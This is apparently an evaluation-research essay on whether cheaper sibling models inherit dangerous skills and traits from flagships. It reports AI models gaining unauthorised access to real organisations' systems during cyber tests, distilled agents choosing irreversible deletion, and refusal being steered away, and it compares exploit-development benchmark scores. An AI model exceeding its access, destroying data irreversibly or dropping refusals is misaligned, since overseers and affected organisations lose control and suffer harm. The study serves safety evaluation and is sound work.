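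Other results suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed on a preference while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open research model. The best learning rate also depends on the rank, so a setting that suits one student can hide the effect in another. For this reason, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports separate learning-rate searches for every rank and for full fine-tuning. It also leaves out students whose answers became incoherent. The effect is real but fragile, and one failed attempt to produce it is weak evidence about other settings.

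### Agents that inherit a readiness to delete

A model can pass on harmful dispositions in the same way as a fondness for wolves. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents that manage files and accounts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

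The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible step. It chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%.

The teacher's preference for deletion accounts for only part of this increase. As a control, Dang and colleagues trained a second teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced every deletion with a reversible action. Its student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, apparently because the short plans had taught it to commit to an action at once. The researchers therefore built a more realistic test, in which the agent could look around before acting and its actions took effect. In this test, the first teacher's student irreversibly destroyed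 something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. This result is stronger because the gap remains large after accounting for the format.

Better filtering didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model check the plans that had passed the word filter. It removed one out of 1,200, and the student trained on the rest was no safer. The word filter may even have helped pass on the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained could itself have carried information about the teacher. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trait also passed between larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

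The student models still almost always complied when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction. An evaluator who tested only clear prohibitions could therefore miss the inherited trait.

### How much of a weakened refusal passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a trait that is closer to misuse. They adjusted a teacher's internal activity as it ran, without retraining it, pushing the activity away from the direction associated with refusal. Depending on the strength of the push, the teacher became slightly or almost completely willing to answer harmful requests. At each strength, the researchers trained a student on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. They trained a control student on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts, then tested all the students on 100 harmful requests.

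The researchers expressed the result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (modified teacher's compliance − normal teacher's compliance)

A ratio of 0 means none of the change passed on, and 1 means all of it did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose from 0.32 under moderate pushes to 0.61 under the strongest. At that point the teacher complied with 92% of the harmful requests and the student with 60%, although the student's training data contained no harmful requests. Llama-2-7B was more resistant. Its student complied with only 5% of requests when the teacher complied with 45%, and with 25% when the teacher complied with 94%, for a ratio of 0.25. A stronger push raised the ratio to 0.32 but also made 19% of the teacher's outputs incoherent.

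Each student started from the same base model as its teacher, so these ratios don't apply to siblings with other starting weights. The experiment also measured willingness to help, not ability. But a sibling that already has an offensive skill becomes more dangerous if it stops refusing to use it. Developers keep helpful-only versions of their flagships for testing, and these results are a good reason not to let those versions write training data for a sibling, even on harmless subjects.

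### Students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used families of small open models whose creators had varied one factor at a time, such as the random initialization or the order of the training data. For each pairing, they trained many students on number lists and counted how many were more likely to name the target animal than every comparable control student.

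| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: the same initial random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: the same initial random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
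| OLMo: different initial random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every pairing produced more successes than chance would explain, so shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary, but they make a very large difference. The weights that matter are the ones at the start of distillation. Sharing the same random weights before pretraining helped much less than sharing the same finished model. In rare cases a preference also passed strongly between unlike models, and one Pythia student that shared neither ingredient with its teacher rose by 61 points. Swapping teacher and student could also change the result a great deal, so an evaluator can't rule out transfer in one direction by testing the other.

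*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It traces the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction prevents the transfer. If different models represent the same trait along different directions, a student built on a different base model could pick up only part of the signal.

Number lists are an extreme case, though, because they mean almost nothing to a reader. Real training data consists of sentences, code and reasoning, which any model can interpret. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested transfer through answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They used these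 answers to train students built from three other base models, then gave the students workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal meant risking harm to someone.

The students picked up their teachers' tendency to avoid or make harmful choices. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful choice 59% of the time after learning from the careful teacher and 31% after learning from the careless one. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 52% and 28%. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had a weaker and less regular effect. The students' tendency to answer plainly harmful requests, a related disposition, didn't follow the teachers in any consistent way.

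Part of the signal was in word choice. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather" or "hold". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two students shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 59% for Granite. A gap remained when another model rewrote the answers. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers made the students more careful, but the careless teacher's students remained less careful than the unmodified teacher's. Plain fine-tuning on safety examples made all the students much less careful.

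Dang and colleagues' evidence across families is harder to interpret. A Qwen student of their Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three runs fell below the original, at 3.6%. The rise of about nine points is also within the range that distillation from unbiased teachers produced in Llama students, and the researchers report no Qwen students trained by unbiased teachers for comparison. Tang and Yen's study is better evidence that dispositions can cross between families, because its students differed only in which version of the teacher generated their training data.

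These results qualify the protection that fresh starting weights offer, but they don't overturn Lee and colleagues' finding. The teachers in the trait experiments would readily show the trait if given the chance, and the researchers hid it by controlling what the teachers wrote about. Lee and colleagues changed the teacher so that it no longer showed the skill, even on the subject in question. A developer that distils a sibling from an unsuppressed flagship and only filters cybersecurity out of the transcripts is repeating the setup of the trait experiments.

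### Skills are harder to pass on by accident

A model's readiness to delete files is a tendency to choose one available action over another. Writing an exploit, however, takes knowledge and many correct steps in a row, which a change in tendencies won't supply. For the most part, learning a skill seems to require training data that demonstrates it.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions. To test a skill that no model could have learned from the internet, the researchers created a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned from 50,000 examples to predict the network's outputs. This teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions, and the researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the original task. They trained a student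 with the same base model on the rest.

The student could then partly do the task. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. Before this training, it had almost never answered in the right format. But the student gained the skill only when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. From the teacher's text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content.

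A skill passed on more easily when the student already had a weak form of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count the letters in a phrase, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. With a different LoRA setting, it reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. Here the student needed only the teacher's text, though it again shared its teacher's base model.

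Exploit writing in a cheaper model is probably closer to letter counting than to the invented task, because a model that codes well already has much of the skill it requires. That would make accidental transfer easier. But letter counting is a single short operation, and the teacher had been trained on it intensively just before generating the training data. The rise from 27% to 60% in letter counting is therefore not an estimate of how much exploit-writing skill would transfer.

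The method that Egan and colleagues propose for finding hidden traits wouldn't find a hidden skill. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, and record how each dataset changes the weights. They then average the changes and play down any direction in which the datasets disagree:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change, S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. The reasoning is that a teacher's temperament colours everything it writes by about the same amount, whereas its skills appear more in some datasets than in others. Coding data carries more coding skill than chat does. The method therefore treats skills as clutter and suppresses them, which is sensible if the aim is to find a bias. An evaluator who wants to know whether exploit writing came across has to test for exploit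 writing.

Skills also pass through the visible content of the training data. Distillation is meant to work this way, and this route matters more for a commercial sibling. Tang and Yen's Qwen-taught students improved on science questions they had never seen, whichever version of the teacher they learned from, even though their base models differed from the teacher's. If a flagship writes thousands of worked solutions to hard programming problems, a sibling can learn from them to track a program's memory and to form and test guesses about a fault. An attacker needs all of these skills, but a filter would not flag the solutions as dangerous.

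### From these experiments to a commercial agent

None of these experiments comes close to distilling a large flagship with suppressed skills into a small commercial agent. Lee and colleagues' distilled models ranged from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and each student had the same design as its teacher, whereas a commercial sibling is normally smaller than its flagship. A smaller student might have less room for an unwanted skill, or it might recover the wanted ones less completely, and experiments with equal sizes can't show which. Shang and colleagues' work with Zephyr-7B comes closer in scale, but it concerned answers to biology questions, not agents that carry out long tasks.

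The choice of skill may matter even more than size. A model can be excellent at English without any ability in Korean, so a teacher can have its Korean completely suppressed and still pass on everything else. Exploit writing is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. A teacher that has unlearned enough to suppress the skill may program poorly. If it still programs well, its outputs will show most of what an attacker needs, and a student will learn this from any starting weights. Distillation, like withheld training, will therefore probably protect better in biology than in cybersecurity.

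Commercial agents also go through more training after distillation. Lee and colleagues tested their student models by deliberately retraining them on the missing skill. A developer might do something similar by accident when it rewards a new coding agent for fixing difficult bugs. A student model could fail to acquire a skill during distillation, then learn part of it before release. Evaluators therefore need to test the model customers will get rather than rely on a test of the freshly distilled one.

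## Measuring the skill with the safeguards switched off

Testing a model with its safeguards on can end up measuring a different model. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber evaluation it tried, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5.1 as sold therefore measures the classifiers and Opus 4.8's skill, but not the skill in the weights that Fable 5.1 shares with Mythos 5.1.

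Evaluators switch off the runtime safeguards before they measure a skill, a practice that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard for cyber evaluations. The score shows what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, a customer with an exemption, or a thief who stole the weights. It doesn't show what an ordinary user can get, or how easily a suppressed skill would return. Switching the safeguards off also makes models in the same family easier to compare, since developers often give them different safeguards.

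These tests need careful isolation. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

Switching off the classifiers leaves refusal training in place, which is why testers also use helpful-only versions. Anthropic ran its biology tests of Opus 5 on a helpful-only version and several snapshots (copies saved at different points in training), and reported the highest score any of them reached. It turned off the production safeguards for the cyber tests but doesn't say whether it also used a helpful-only version. If it used the ordinary model, any refusal counted as a failure. Refusals probably made little difference, though. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of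 trials on a test of exploits for the Firefox browser, so it refused outright in at most about an eighth of them.

A helpful-only version can understate a model's ability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or did badly on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses its expert testers noticed were worse in that version than in the released model. A tester who wants to measure the model's best performance has to run both versions and take the higher score, though this slightly overstates ability because luck raises some scores.

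### What the four cyber tests score

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker might be able to use. A model can often show that one exists by crashing the program. It is much harder to turn the crash into an exploit that makes the program do what the attacker wants. Cyber tests differ considerably in how much credit they give for the steps in between.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench to measure those steps separately. It uses 41 since-repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair, and software checks its work for 16 capabilities arranged in five tiers. The lowest tiers cover reaching and triggering the flaw, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code inside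 the V8 process. No human or language model does the scoring, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). The higher-tier checks run several times with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by copying an address that worked once. Anthropic runs each vulnerability ten times, five of them with automatic reminders to keep trying, for a total of 410 runs.

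Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google project that looks for crashes in widely used open-source software by feeding it automatically generated input. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. The model gets a fully patched program and no hint of where a flaw might be, so it has to find one before it can exploit it. A crash involving a memory error scores 0.2, and the score rises with the attacker's control over memory, up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Anthropic regards scores above 0.4 as a sign of more serious risk.

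Anthropic developed the Firefox 147 test with Mozilla. It starts from 50 categories of crash that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser, so it mostly measures skill at exploiting bugs rather than finding them. The model chooses a promising crash and tries to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. A working exploit scores 1.0, partial control scores 0.5, and anything less scores 0. Anthropic runs five trials for each category, or 250 in all.

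In the Firefox test, the model attacks only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real product, so a full score does not mean the model has built a working attack on someone using Firefox. The model can also choose among the crashes, so many of its successful exploits may rely on the same few flaws.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack in which each stage depends on earlier ones, choose between possible routes, and recover from mistakes. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents and runs them on simulated networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. It keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. Anthropic uses nine challenges and reports the average share that a model solves. Because there are so few, an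 unusually good or bad result on one can shift a model's average by as much as 11 percentage points.

### How close each sibling comes to Mythos 5

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, its flagship at the time, and with two other models in the family, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The table gives results with the safeguards off. Each percentage in brackets is a model's result as a share of Mythos 5's. A dash means the card's text gives no result for Sonnet 5.

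| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 132 | 99 (75%) | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16, with reminders | 10.80 | 10.14 (94%) | 5.56 (51%) | 4.18 (39%) |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 221 | 131 (59%) | 22 (10%) | – |
| Firefox 147: trials with at least partial control | 90.0% | 87.2% (97%) | 68.8% (76%) | – |
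| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 80% | 79.4% (99%) | 38.5% (48%) | – |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 13 | 4 (31%) | 0 (0%) | – |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 47.0% | 33.7% (72%) | 24.4% (52%) | 3.3% (7%) |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5, the flagship, but completes fewer exploits. It reaches 94% to 99% of Mythos 5's result on measures that give credit for early steps, but only 31% to 75% on those that count only complete exploits. The lowest and highest figures, 31% and 99%, both come from OSS-Fuzz.

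The 99% may partly reflect a limit of the test. The newer and stronger Mythos 5.1 scored on 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. If models of different strength all stop near 80%, the remaining targets may be out of reach for all of them, and the test can't show which model is better at finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI describes a similar problem with older cyber tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview on tests where both scored close to the maximum, but harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed a large gap in exploit development.

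The 31% is unreliable for a different reason, which is that it comes from 4 successes against 13. Even if the successes were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 7% to just under 100%. The Firefox result, 131 exploits against 221, is better evidence that Opus 5 is worse at exploitation, because the counts are much larger.

However, a model's score as a share of the flagship's is a poor measure of danger. Opus 4.8 produced two full exploits in 410 ExploitBench runs, while Opus 5 produced 99, or about one in four runs. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one exploit to work, so the rise from 2 to 99 probably matters more than the remaining gap between 99 and the flagship's 132. Evaluators should therefore report the number of successes alongside the share.

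Partial scores also help explain why a model scored zero. Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench but showed about four of the 16 capabilities on average, so it evidently attempted the work and got stuck. That is better evidence of a real limit than a zero from a model that might have refused.

A fifth test, ExploitGym, gives similar results. Models must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits across a much wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system. An exploit counts only if it uses the intended vulnerability, because a model can sometimes get in through an easier one. In results Cheng and colleagues published in May, Mythos Preview got in on 226 tasks and used the intended flaw in 157 of them. Opus 4.6 got in on 36 and used the intended flaw in 15, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview. By July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was approaching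 Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. In Anthropic's version of the test, though, the model being tested also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so it could raise its score by judging leniently.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found almost no gap between it and the Mythos models. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in eight of ten attempts, which the institute considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In a similar simulation with basic security measures, Opus 5's best attempt went one step further than any earlier model's, but on average it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model. It didn't finish a simulation of an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had completed, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

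The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they had access. Its simulations contain planted weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model can probably exploit many of these without the difficult work that ExploitBench and Firefox 147 require, which may be why Opus 5 does relatively better here. No human defenders respond to the attacks in these simulations, so none of the models has shown that it could succeed against a well-defended company.

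### How much general progress achieved without cyber training

The trade site SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented Opus 5's weakness at exploitation as the intended result of leaving cyber tasks out of its training. Anthropic makes a weaker claim in the card.

A comparison with Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of how much general improvement can do without such training. For each test, the fraction of the older model's gap that Opus 5 closed is

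(Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

This comes to 75% for full exploits on ExploitBench, 55% for full exploits on Firefox and 41% for CyScenarioBench. On OSS-Fuzz, it is 99% for targets with any score and 31% for top scores. So in one generation, a cheaper line of models closed a large part of the gap with the flagship, although its developer did not set out to teach it cyber skills.

The UK AI Security Institute has noticed the same pattern elsewhere. According to the news site The Decoder, the institute thinks the ability to carry out cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, leaving cyber tasks out of a cheaper model's training delays the skill but doesn't prevent it.

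The lack of cyber training may still have held Opus 5 back, since it is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploits but about equal in general ability. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models are also close on demanding technical work. Opus 5 did slightly better at speeding up code for AI chips. On a task that involved writing a compiler, it passed 80.9% of the complex tests, compared with 85.3% for Mythos 5. Its compiler result was therefore 95% of Mythos 5's, while its result for full Firefox exploits was 59% of Mythos 5's.

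Another plausible reason is that Opus 5 checks its work too much. Anthropic noticed that it tended to get stuck in needless checking during long biology projects. Exploit development can also be long and uncertain, so the same habit could lead it to develop fewer exploits even if it had trained on cyber tasks. An index that averages many shorter tests could easily fail to reflect this kind of weakness.

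### The missing control

An experiment could separate these explanations. Anthropic would train a twin of Opus 5, with the same design, the same amount of computing power and the same data plus a set of cyber tasks, and then test both models. If F is the flagship's score, S the sibling's and T the twin's, then

F − S = (F − T) + (T − S)

The left-hand side is the gap, which anyone can calculate from a system card. On the right, T − S is the effect of withholding the cyber tasks, and F − T is the effect of everything else, such as the flagship's size. On the Firefox test, F − S is 90 exploits. Withheld training would explain the whole gap if the twin also produced 221 exploits, and none of it if the twin produced only 131. The twin could also outperform the flagship, in which case the gap would understate the effect of withholding the tasks.

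Anthropic has not published results for a twin model whose training included the material it left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the skill gap comes from that omission. O'Brien and colleagues had such a twin for their filtered biology models, but those models were small. A twin of a commercial model would cost about as much to train as the original.

Some easier comparisons would still help. A developer that suppresses a skill late in training could test a copy saved just before that step. This would take little extra work, since Anthropic already saves and tests snapshots during training. For skills withheld from the start, a developer could train pairs of small models, one with cyber tasks and one without, and see how the difference between them changes with model size. An outside evaluator can only compare the sibling with models of similar general ability, as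 with the index scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. This is the weakest of the three approaches, because such models differ in many other ways.

### Opus 4.7, where Anthropic tried to reduce the skill

Anthropic said it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, so a before-and-after comparison would be especially useful. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's published scores are 73.1% for Opus 4.7, 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 reached 88% of Mythos Preview's score, and Opus 4.6 reached 89%.

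A newer model usually improves on the one before it, so a flat score is weak evidence that the reduction had some effect. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber section of the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.67 on the same test, about seven points below the later figure. The model's weights were presumably the same both times, so the test setup most likely changed. If the setup can move a score by seven points, we can learn almost nothing from a difference of 0.7 points. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym because the best models now score at or near the maximum.

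Opus 4.7 looks further behind on harder tasks. It passed 48.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks, while Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Opus 4.7's score was therefore 71% of Mythos Preview's, compared with 88% on the easier test. The harder test measures the gap between the two models better, but it can't show how much of the gap the reduction caused.

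The early ExploitBench results can't settle this either. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while every other model scored zero with the same standard software. A zero is therefore no sign that anyone deliberately weakened a particular model.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts that were exploited in real life after the models' training data ended, and had each model try to steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Opus 4.7 was the only other Anthropic model tested that could exploit one of the contracts, Truebit. In this area at least, it could do something that older Anthropic models could not, even though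 Anthropic had tried to weaken its cyber skills.

Anthropic's reduction may have been narrow and did not affect smart contracts, it may have slowed progress everywhere without stopping it, or it may have had very little effect. Testing the same model before and after the reduction would distinguish these possibilities much better than comparing it with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

### When the flagship changes

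A sibling's share also depends on which flagship a tester compares it with. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published results for Mythos 5.1, again with the safeguards off. The next table compares Opus 5 with both flagships.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Share of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 99 | 132 | 75% | 222 | 45% |
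| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 59% | 245 | 53% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 4 | 13 | 31% | 17 | 24% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 79.4% | 80% | 99% | 78.7% | 101% |

On ExploitBench, Opus 5's share fell from 75% to 45% even though Opus 5 had not changed. A developer could truthfully report that its cheaper model had fallen further behind the flagship when the cheaper model was as dangerous as before. The Firefox share barely moved, partly because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials and had almost no room to improve. That test will soon be of little use for comparing flagships, but it can still show whether a cheaper model is catching up.

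Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the flagship, Mythos 5.1, and matched or beat it on every cyber test in Anthropic's card. That included exploit development, where Opus 5 had been far behind the flagship two months earlier, in July. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 also costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work.

An evaluator can't assume that a cheaper model's score applies to its successor, even if the developer describes the new model as a routine upgrade. A report should also name the flagship and the version of each test, so that readers can tell whether a percentage changed because of the cheaper model, the flagship or the test.

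### Biology scores

The biology tests show no comparable gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports 0.59 for Opus 5, 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 reached 105% of Mythos 5's score, and even Sonnet 5, which solved almost none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, reached 80%.

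Opus 5 no longer led Mythos 5 after Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' settings for reasoning and effort. On the updated version, Anthropic reports 0.59 for Mythos 5, 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.55 for Opus 5. The order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reversed even though neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and that seems right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at this test, and both score far above the experts.

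Two longer tests measure whether a model working as an agent can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, almost the same as Mythos 5.1's 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic plans to retire another test, on evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

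Anthropic also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on two tests of biological design that do not involve dangerous pathogens. In the first, models predict how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of the 57 human participants and about as well as Mythos 5. When both models could study graded reports from earlier attempts, Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. In the second, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of this test.

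We would expect these results, because Anthropic reports suppressing biology skills in these models only through refusal training and runtime safeguards, and its tests included a version without either.

The tests may also miss a gap because most have a fixed answer or a clear score. In cybersecurity, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 appeared mainly in the long work of completing an exploit. The biological equivalent would be an open-ended research project, which usually needs human participants and expert graders. Anthropic ran no human trials or expert testing for Opus 5, partly because it judged Mythos 5 to still be the stronger model in biology.

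Anthropic did use human participants for later models, and the gap was wider in those tests. In one exercise, described in a passage of the Mythos 5.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes, teams of biologists and specialists in using AI had 16 hours to produce a research plan with a model's help. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. On this measure, Opus 5.5 gave 56% of the benefit of Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic had found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and the previous flagship, Mythos 5.1, across its biology tests.

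The 56% figure is rough because it relies on graders' guesses about work that nobody did, and because the teams' own skill may have affected the results as much as the model did. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so neither model came close to replacing expert judgement. Still, the exercise is closer to real research than a multiple-choice test is, and an evaluator who relied only on automated scores could miss a large difference between a sibling and its flagship.

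## Testing what tools, time and repeated attempts add

Even with the safeguards off, a model's score depends on how long the tester lets it work, how many times it can try, and which scaffold (the agent's software and tools) it uses. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before they answer or act. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs, other prompts or a different scaffold could reveal abilities its tests missed.

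The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer flagship, finished it in seven of ten. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, close to Sol's 70% for a single attempt.

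Siblings are usually cheap, so an attacker can afford more attempts with them. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. Suppose a sibling costs a fifth as much per attempt as the flagship and succeeds a quarter as often. Each success then costs 20% less with the sibling. A test that gave both models the same number of attempts would show only that the flagship succeeds four times as often, making the sibling look safer than it is.

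The formula can also overstate the danger. A model that fails because it doesn't understand a problem will probably fail the same way next time, so attempts are rarely independent. On a live network, each failure also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. OpenAI scores single attempts on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, partly because security systems look for large numbers of attempts. But defenders don't see the failures if the attacker develops the exploit on a private copy of the target software.

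### Reminders and repeated trials

Opus 5 averaged 9.62 of the 16 capabilities on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, when it received no reminders. With automatic reminders whenever it stopped before completing an exploit or using all 300 turns, the average rose about 5%, to 10.14.

Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that a model set to think hard would run out of turns before time. It used the benchmark's own scaffold rather than designing one to improve scores, so the 5% increase measures only the effect of a simple reminder. An attacker with a better scaffold might gain much more.

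Running the same task several times made a bigger difference, and it helped the flagship most. Anthropic also reports the share of the 16 capabilities that each model showed across three trials combined. The table compares this share with the single-trial average, with reminders in both cases.

| Model | Average in one trial | Three trials together | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
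| Mythos 5 | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 63% | 70% | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 31% | 5 |

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 grew from about four points to eight. Perhaps Mythos 5 gets stuck at different places in different trials, while Opus 5 more often gets stuck at the same place.

### Gaps that widen with time

ExploitGym's 869 exploit-writing tasks cover 502 flaws in ordinary applications and libraries, 181 in Chrome's V8 engine and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts each task with the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It gets no credit for partial progress. Anthropic ran the test with a two-hour limit and again with a six-hour limit.

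Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in the two-hour version of the test but fell behind in the six-hour version. The two-hour version alone would have understated Mythos 5's lead, though short time limits can also overstate a lead.

One possible explanation is that Opus 5 is faster, so it gets more done in two hours. Another is that the tasks still unsolved after two hours require many steps in sequence, which the larger model handles better. Mowshowitz suspects that size matters most on the most complex tasks. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by plotting successes against the amount of text each model produced, which removes the advantage of speed.

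A wider gap at six hours may not keep growing. Suppose a sibling solves a task in 2% of attempts and the flagship solves it in 10%. After one attempt, the gap is 8 percentage points. After ten attempts, it is 47 points, because the sibling has an 18% chance of at least one success and the flagship has a 65% chance. After a hundred attempts, those chances are 87% and almost 100%, so the gap is down to 13 points. More attempts can eventually close the gap only if the sibling has some chance of solving the task.

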